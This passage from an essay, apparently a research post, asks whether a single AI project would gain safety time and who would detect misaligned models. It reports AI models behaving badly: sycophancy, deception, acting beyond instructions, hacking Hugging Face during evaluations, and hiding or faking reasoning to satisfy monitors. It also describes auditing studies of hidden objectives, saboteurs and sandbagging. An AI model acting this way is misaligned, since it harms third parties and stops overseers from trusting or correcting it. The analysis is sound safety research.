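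A more basic limitation is that Armstrong and colleagues assume full precautions always work, so a lone team in their model would take them and face no risk. Their teams decide how careful to be and never overlook anything. The model therefore supports the claim that a single project would have less reason to hurry, but it can't show that the project would find a hidden fault in the time it gained.

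### Does it help if rivals know where they stand?

In each row of the table, the risk never falls as the teams learn more, and it usually rises. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising and called it an information hazard. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that it would lack if it knew nothing. It is always safest if teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. If they know their own skill anyway, making all skills public sometimes helps. With two teams, and *µ* and enmity both at 0.5, it lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

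This seems to count against diffuse development, in which everyone can see who is ahead from public releases and league tables. But the harmful information in the model is about capability, not safety. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider what happens when a company publishes a failed safety test or lets outsiders look for faults. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since rivals can also learn how good an AI system is from a thorough account of its dangerous abilities. Even so, the result is not an argument against outside inspection.

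Later models also weaken the result itself. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, learning about a rival has opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) go further in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and find that secrecy can do harm. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is small, the firms race. If it is large enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without any government. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. The restraint works because each firm sees the other speed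 up and can respond. If a firm can hide its new abilities until it deploys them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so cheating is more profitable. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for firms that would each stop if the other did. When these firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition.

The difference comes mostly from timing. The teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can use information only to cut corners. Today's companies watch one another for years and can show restraint when their rivals do, which is closer to the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe. Their result therefore seems the better guide to whether companies should disclose what their internal models can do.

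### Slowing several companies at once

One of Forethought's replies to the case for merging is that regulation could reduce racing between Western projects without merging them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some idea of how much a binding rule might achieve.

Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Reaching the second stage early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain. With three companies, each therefore counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner.

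| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets one research share for every company. With a single company, Gan's equation for the racing pace reduces to the equation for the common rule, because the company has no rival to beat and nobody else bears the danger. So in this model a complete merger and a binding rule are equally good, and the choice between them depends on which one a government could establish and enforce.

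A merger has an advantage over a rule that slows every company, because each company would gain by speeding up again. The rule would need inspectors, and a company might cheat where they can't see. A single project has no rival companies that could cheat, although Forethought notes that teams inside it might still race each other. Voluntary safety measures do less than either a merger or a rule. The September 2026 accord between the White House and six companies sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Even if audits made every company raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would also put more into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%.

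The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and none of these percentages is a forecast. If the risk from racing is 25%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. If the risk is below about 12%, companies don't race as hard as Gan assumes under any version of the prize. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though Gan points out that the risk should be higher for a period of full-speed development than for AI in general.

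Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, which matters more than the exact inputs. A common rule or a merger would need 51 extra months to bring the risk down to 6%, but American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The row with a delay of at most 12 months is therefore more realistic for the United States acting alone. That delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, to 47%.

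### Competing to be safe

Competition might also push companies towards caution. Forethought notes that firms have a reason to build safer systems if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Amodei has tried to use competition this way, in a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". As part of this strategy, he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

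Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rejects the bargain for this reason. He argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. He also worries that candidates will name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

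Competition for hires could plausibly reward safety measures that candidates can see, such as a published safety policy. But it is unlikely to reward a company for spending six extra weeks investigating an odd test result that nobody outside has heard of, and catching a concealed fault takes that kind of patience. Amodei doesn't rely on hiring alone, since the same essay proposes legislation that would bind every frontier company.

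### China, and the will to pause

The best argument that a merger would give developers more time is that combining the West's computing power would speed up its AI development at first, lengthening its lead over China. The West could later use that lead to pause between human-level and superhuman AI, when a pause is most useful.

Forethought lists several ways this could fail. A single project might be slow and bureaucratic, and might produce fewer new ideas. China might centralise too, and might be better at it. It might also try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

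Being behind could also lead China to develop AI unsafely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose it. Players also responded to their opponent's last move. Volunteers in a game are weak evidence about governments, but the finding fits the theory. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind won't use a risky technology before it catches up, provided the rivalry is only moderate or the state isn't very capable. China is very capable, so the outcome depends on how hostile the relationship becomes. An American project founded to defeat China would probably make it more hostile.

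Forethought warns that a government which had justified centralising as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. Suppose a merger extended the American lead from six months to twelve. Safety researchers would gain time only if the project's leaders were willing to let China catch up by several months, after telling the public that this must never happen.

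The value of a single project's extra time depends on how much time alignment needs. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). If he is right, neither a single Western project nor a well-regulated group of companies would have enough time without an agreement with China. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but they agreed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. A single project helps most if alignment needs a few extra months, which is more time than racing companies would have but no more than a merged project's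 lead.

### What people inside the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and a later copy lists 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

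The letter is good evidence that people who build frontier AI feel unable to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence for a single project. The signatories asked for ways to pace several developers together, not for a merger or even an immediate slowdown. Ilya Sutskever added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse. Signing was also easy, because it committed no company to anything.

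RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explained why even a worried company might keep developing AI. Suppose it thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it reaches the goal first, and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. This is enmity in the sense of the 2013 model, and it requires no malice, only a low opinion of competitors. A single national project would remove this reasoning between domestic companies, but its leaders could apply it to China.

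On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that its main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

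Lifland's estimate is much smaller. His group's modelling suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continued. Staff could keep finding better methods and improving existing models, and the next training run will benefit from that work. Gould and Bostock (2026) make the same point in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which considers a proposed wait before companies use new models for research. Research would continue during the wait with slightly older models.

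The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's staff gained at least six weeks to improve their methods and defences before training of this model began, while hospitals, regulators and rival companies gained two or three days. The delay may not have slowed Anthropic down. Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The outside evaluators who Amodei says now work inside the company could probably find out, but none of them has published an answer.

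Anthropic's delay, which no accident forced, is evidence against the strongest form of the argument for merging, that companies in a race can never risk waiting. It is not evidence that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead, or that its rivals would wait too. In Gan's model, if one of three companies cuts its capability research almost to nothing, which is much more than Anthropic gave up, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring.

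A state project that postponed one training run while its researchers carried on would also gain only a few days. To gain months, it would have to stop the research as well. It could do so without an American rival taking its place, an advantage no private company has today. But Anthropic's decision is weak evidence of whether the leaders of such a project would stop, since they would answer to a government that had promised to beat China.

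## Who is more likely to notice a misaligned model: a small cleared team or many outsiders?

Extra time helps only if somebody notices a fault. In a secret project, a small team with deep access to the model would have to notice it. A public model has far more people watching it, but most of them see only its answers.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a small team would probably misjudge whether its model is misaligned. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that whoever builds AGI first will keep it secret for some months, because the project's leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up, or a government shutdown. The Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because its leaders feared losing their funding. Secrecy also becomes easier as AI takes over research, because fewer employees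 have to know what the newest system can do.

At the time of writing, he guessed that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears about it, though he offers no data for this. He expects leaders to aim for a longer gap once they have AGI, and to use that time to build more powerful systems with it.

Inside the project, a few dozen people would be responsible for aligning the latest systems and judging whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. Kokotajlo expects company leaders to bring in the White House even if they care only about their own power, because a President who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew the secret would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The project would consult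 few outside experts, since each one might leak.

A small cleared team could reach the wrong answer even if its members were competent, because they would have taken the risks and approved the alignment methods themselves, and would want to believe that the methods had worked. Kokotajlo imagines them considering a plan to retrain the system so that people could monitor its thoughts. The plan would take time and money and produce a weaker system, and they could tell themselves that the model probably wasn't thinking anything terrible. If the model was only pretending to be aligned, its good behaviour would seem to confirm what they hoped. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned. His rough odds for several kinds of misalignment add up to 95% and include two categories he never defines, so the argument can't rely on them.

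This reasoning does not depend on the number of projects. If three competing companies hid their best models, only a few dozen people would judge each company's models. The argument counts against a single state project mainly because a state would probably classify the work and would have legal means of punishing leaks that a company lacks.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would set off an intense race that someone would win by cutting corners on safety. He now believes that this race is largely happening anyway and that rivals are already going about as fast as they can. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies have built, whether or not the American public does. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Kokotajlo had also been treating openness as all or nothing, but there is a middle course in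 which the public knows what the latest models can do and scientists can study them, while the weights stay secured. He says he isn't confident in any of this.

His point about spying applies better to China than to other American companies, which have no intelligence services. A detailed account of a hidden model's abilities would show those companies which lines of research are productive and help them raise money. That would make the outcome worse if rivals who can see one another's progress cut corners, as in Armstrong's model, but not if they restrain each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's.

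### How much more brainpower?

Kokotajlo proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models a company uses internally. He estimates that his proposals would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the models and checking the arguments for their safety. He doesn't explain the range, but his numbers allow a rough check.

If "a few dozen" means 40 people, ten thousand outsiders outnumber them 250 to 1, which is well within his range. But the insiders work on this full time. Forty people working 40 hours a week put in 1,600 hours, while ten thousand academics who each spare two hours a week put in 20,000, only 12.5 times as many. To reach 1,000 times, all ten thousand would have to work full time against an inside team of ten. The bottom of his range therefore looks much more realistic than the top.

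Insiders can also use AI to do some of the auditing. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic described three AI agents it had built to carry out parts of an alignment audit, because human audits are slow and hard to validate. It was already using them on its Claude 4 models. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran an auditing agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,600 audits. A company with its own data centres could run far more than that in a week. These agents may share faults with the model they are auditing, particularly if the same company trained both, so they are a weaker check than the same number of independent people. A secret project that used them would have enough hours for auditing, but it would still lack people with different ideas about what might be wrong and no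 stake in the result.

Outsiders have a disadvantage too. Stix and colleagues point out that researchers outside a company have the least understanding of the models it uses only internally. They think a company could plausibly run such models with incomplete safeguards and little scrutiny, although they found no public evidence either way.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions. This was misalignment in the plain sense, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for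 it".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

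Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A few of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that this one felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and launched it.

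The rollout of the GPT‑4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a great many had encountered the fault by then.

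This episode is usually described as users catching what the company had missed, which is mostly fair. VentureBeat reported that the rollback came after widespread complaints. But users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also helped cause the flattery, and users in the trial had approved of it, perhaps because flattery is easier to recognise when everyone else is getting it too. People inside the company noticed first, but they had a vague impression and no measurement, and their employer overruled them. That is close to what Kokotajlo predicts for a secret project, except that here the public found out within days.

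Outsiders were less able to find the cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the rollback, and he pointed to changes in them that could explain the flattery. OpenAI attributes the flattery mainly to the training rewards, which nobody outside the company could examine.

### What outsiders found by retraining a model

Some faults would never come up in ordinary conversation, and outsiders have to look for them. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The retrained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

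*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model in the original study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The second figure is the fairer measure of how common the behaviour was. As a control, Betley's group used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

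Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then reproduced the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and got the same effect from bad advice in eight other fields, including health and law. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model they had trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues could also examine GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate features, to compare the model before and after the retraining. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. Strengthening one of them, the "toxic persona" feature, made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained versions. This feature sometimes revealed a problem before the model's answers did, so they suggest using it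 as an early warning. They also found that about 200 harmless training examples were enough to repair the model trained on insecure code.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can explain misalignment, not just discover it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. Blocking a persona-related part of the model's internal activity during retraining cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding that part to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three retrained models, one each for medicine, finance and sports, and found misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. These rates aren't comparable with Betley's 6%, because the models, training data and questions all differ.

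Betley's group found a way that training can go wrong, rather than a misaligned product. Their finding is useful to every developer, including those whose models no outsider may access. It is less clear how often this happens by accident. Wang and colleagues studied a more realistic case, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

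### The model that OpenAI's staff stopped

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of insiders catching a problem before release. OpenAI had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, and on 28 September the company confirmed that it had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it would also go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within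 authorised limits and the other on reporting what it had done.

No customer had to encounter the fault first, which is an advantage over the GPT-4o case. It is also evidence against the strongest reading of Kokotajlo's argument, since a company about to launch a flagship product accepted bad news from its own staff. At the time of the sycophantic update 17 months earlier, OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress and rarely to block a launch. After the rollback, it promised to let such behaviour stop a release even when it couldn't measure the problem precisely. Public embarrassment over one model may have helped insiders stop another, though OpenAI hasn't drawn that connection. A project that never released anything would not get this kind of correction.

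The case is limited evidence for inside detection, for two reasons. GPT-6.1 Astra visibly failed existing tests, so catching it shows little about whether insiders would catch a model that deceives people well enough to pass. Outsiders also can't tell how serious the problem was, because they never had the model. They learned of the decision only because The Wall Street Journal reported it earlier the same day.

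*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Anthropic's own checks. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, examined five models, three of which colleagues had trained to sabotage the company. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarm about the two harmless models. But the sample was small, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal their actions, which would have made the task much harder, so the result is reassuring only about saboteurs that don't try to hide.

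### Agents on the open internet

Outsiders can sometimes notice a misbehaving model before its release. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The company had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

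This incident counts against trusting developers to notice first, because Hugging Face announced the attack three days before OpenAI, the developer, saw anything odd. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, which the company had detected and analysed largely with its own AI. OpenAI's technical report says that the company first noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July. OpenAI connected this activity to the break-in and began containing it the next day, then told the public on 21 July.

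Hugging Face had no access to the models, but it found the intrusion from the traces they left on its systems. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Only OpenAI could link the attack to particular models. By the time Hugging Face detected the intrusion, the agents had already reached internal data sets and credentials. Hugging Face is also an AI company with unusually good tools, and a hospital or town council might not have noticed the intrusion at all.

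Britain's AISI has features of both groups, because it is a small government team that works outside the companies but tests their most advanced models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's paper, as quoted by Willison, says these occurred across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges between 25 and 28 July. The actions targeted real people and organisations but failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It couldn't establish how far the models had recognised that the people were real. So even a specialist team with the full record of a model's actions may be unable to tell whether the model was malign or confused.

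Insiders and outsiders also work together. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from Anthropic, AISI and two other organisations, reports four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Counting such cases won't show which side catches more faults. A company that finds a fault before release can fix it and tell nobody, whereas a fault that users find is public from the start, so the known cases probably understate how much insiders catch. They also leave out every fault that both sides missed.

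### How much an inspector needs to see

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the reward models that score an AI system's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Then they gave the model to four teams who didn't know what the objective was and asked them to find it.

Three of the four teams succeeded, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the model's training data. The methods available among the teams included talking to the model, examining its internal workings, and analysing its training data. The team without the data failed. One failure among four teams can't rule out other explanations, such as a difference in skill. But it is consistent with how the model acquired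 its objective, because the training data contained evidence that the model was trained to keep out of its answers.

AuditBench tested the effect of access on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of an open model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A guess succeeded if it captured the real behaviour. The investigator could always chat with the model and set its standing instructions, and in most runs it had one further tool.

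| Further tool | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a separate automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

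The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without it, the last three tools did no better than plain chat. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped with some of the easier models but never matched the best of the other tools. Pushing a model towards honesty hurt the investigation because the model often confessed to things it hadn't done, and the investigator followed the false leads.

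The tools that worked best get the model to produce text that resembles what it was trained on, so they have something in common with the training data in Marks's experiment. This result may therefore not contradict the idea that deeper access is better, as it seems to. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped. When the investigator made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

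Chat products don't let ordinary customers write the model's half of the conversation or remove the chat format, so most outsiders are in the same position as the investigator who had only plain chat. Having many investigators can sometimes make up for this, but only if plain chat has some chance of exposing the behaviour. Another AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone raised a specific bill, and in one version plain chat exposed this in only 1 of 16 attempts. If 100 independent investigators each had the same 1 in 16 chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But they would submit 1,000 guesses between them, nearly all wrong, and somebody would have to recognise the right one.

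Neither adding investigators nor giving them tools helped much against the best-hidden behaviours. In the hardest group to audit among the models most effectively trained in concealment, investigators succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Stronger investigators might do better, since Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But they warn that behaviours researchers implant on purpose may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. They also cite an experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which outsider-style access, with no view of the model's internal workings, wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

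*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) finds that auditors can partly substitute access, data and compute for one another. It also finds that detectors that could read a model's hidden states did no better on unfamiliar kinds of deception than detectors that couldn't, plausibly because they had specialised in the kind they learned from. A small team that builds all its detectors from the same examples could easily have this problem without knowing it.

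### Faults that both might miss

Kokotajlo divides alignment failures into those that lead a system to stop people noticing and those that don't. Almost every real case here is of the second kind. Outsiders clearly help catch these failures, because they try things nobody at the company thought to measure and notice damage to their own systems. Even a very good small team would probably miss some of what they find.

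Hidden misalignment is the more dangerous kind, and the evidence on it comes from experiments in which researchers hid the problem themselves. These experiments suggest that people are more likely to find it if they can see the training data, or can at least make the model imitate that data. Ten thousand outsiders who can only chat with the model would mostly fail in the same ways. An outside group with deeper access could do as well as an inside one, since nothing in Marks's experiment required the auditors to work for the developer.

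Public use may expose a misaligned model before testing does, whoever runs the tests, because the model might behave well only when it suspects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which the model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it, and warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. But customers can expose misalignment only if they give the model an occasion to misbehave and can recognise the result, and someone asking for a recipe does neither. A misaligned system might also wait for an opportunity that no customer could offer, such as control over the training of its successor.

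Insiders could watch for that, if they were willing to believe what they saw. OpenAI's staff had warning signs about both GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company heeded them only with Astra. The signs were stronger that time, but the company also remembered having publicly ignored the earlier ones.

The isolated data centre in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would remove another source of warnings. It would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but then Hugging Face could not have raised the alarm, and only the people inside the data centre could have noticed that the agents had started looking for a way out.

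## Should a model be public before it is used to build its successor?

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

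The sources are anonymous, and nobody has counted how many of their colleagues agree. But outsiders have seen signs of the gap. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude, and unreleased models were involved in security incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Staff at AI companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some favour a compromise in which the companies keep the models internal but sell products built on them for science, mathematics or office work. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither spokesperson ruled out internal-only use.

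Under that option, outsiders would have no model to examine, but the developer could still use it to build the next one, and a hidden fault matters most in that work.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

The simplest measure of the gap is the time between staff getting access to a model and the public getting it. Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months used this measure. The result still depends on which starting date is chosen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dated Anthropic's internal models from the day most employees could use them, but a small research group might have had them for weeks by then.

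The gap can also be measured in capability. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's chart to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. The average lead was 5.4 points after allowing for the rollback of the public model Fable.

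The same model can show different amounts of progress on different indexes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that outside estimates placed Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index, while on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks and more tasks in which a model works through many steps alone, while high scores on Epoch's depend more on mathematics. A commenter replied that the Epoch estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's numbers, so the conversion may explain some of the difference.

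A company's internal model could be much more capable than its public one even if both have the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on Epoch's index but hardly changed the loss.

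Some tests have also become too easy. Todd estimated that Mythos would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's set took 30 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even in public models.

Whichever index is right, the same delay matters more when progress is faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's index scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that speed, a 60-day lag contains as much progress as 114 days used to. To keep the capability gap from growing, Anthropic would have to cut a 60-day lag to about 32 days.

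The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. At that rate, a 60-day lag covers as much progress as 84 days did before. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

### Amodei's waiting period

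In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposed a law that would delay the use of new models in AI research. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which no person intervenes or understands what is happening. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He sees no reason to ban the mundane jobs companies have used models for for years, such as writing code to filter training data.

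He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. The wording allows safety research, although this overlaps with capabilities research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably probably also makes it a better research assistant.

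Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capabilities research. Lotz lists this alongside the company's other voluntary steps, including the delay to pretraining and a pause on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from being unable to stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by only 84 days, even if nobody made any progress while waiting. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer period until competitors must do the same.

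Lifland thinks the experiment has some value, partly as practice. In his group's model, 14-day waits throughout the coming acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls the assumptions behind these longer delays generous, because they apply the wait to every incremental improvement from January 2027. The effect would be smaller if a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each short of "significantly greater" capability.

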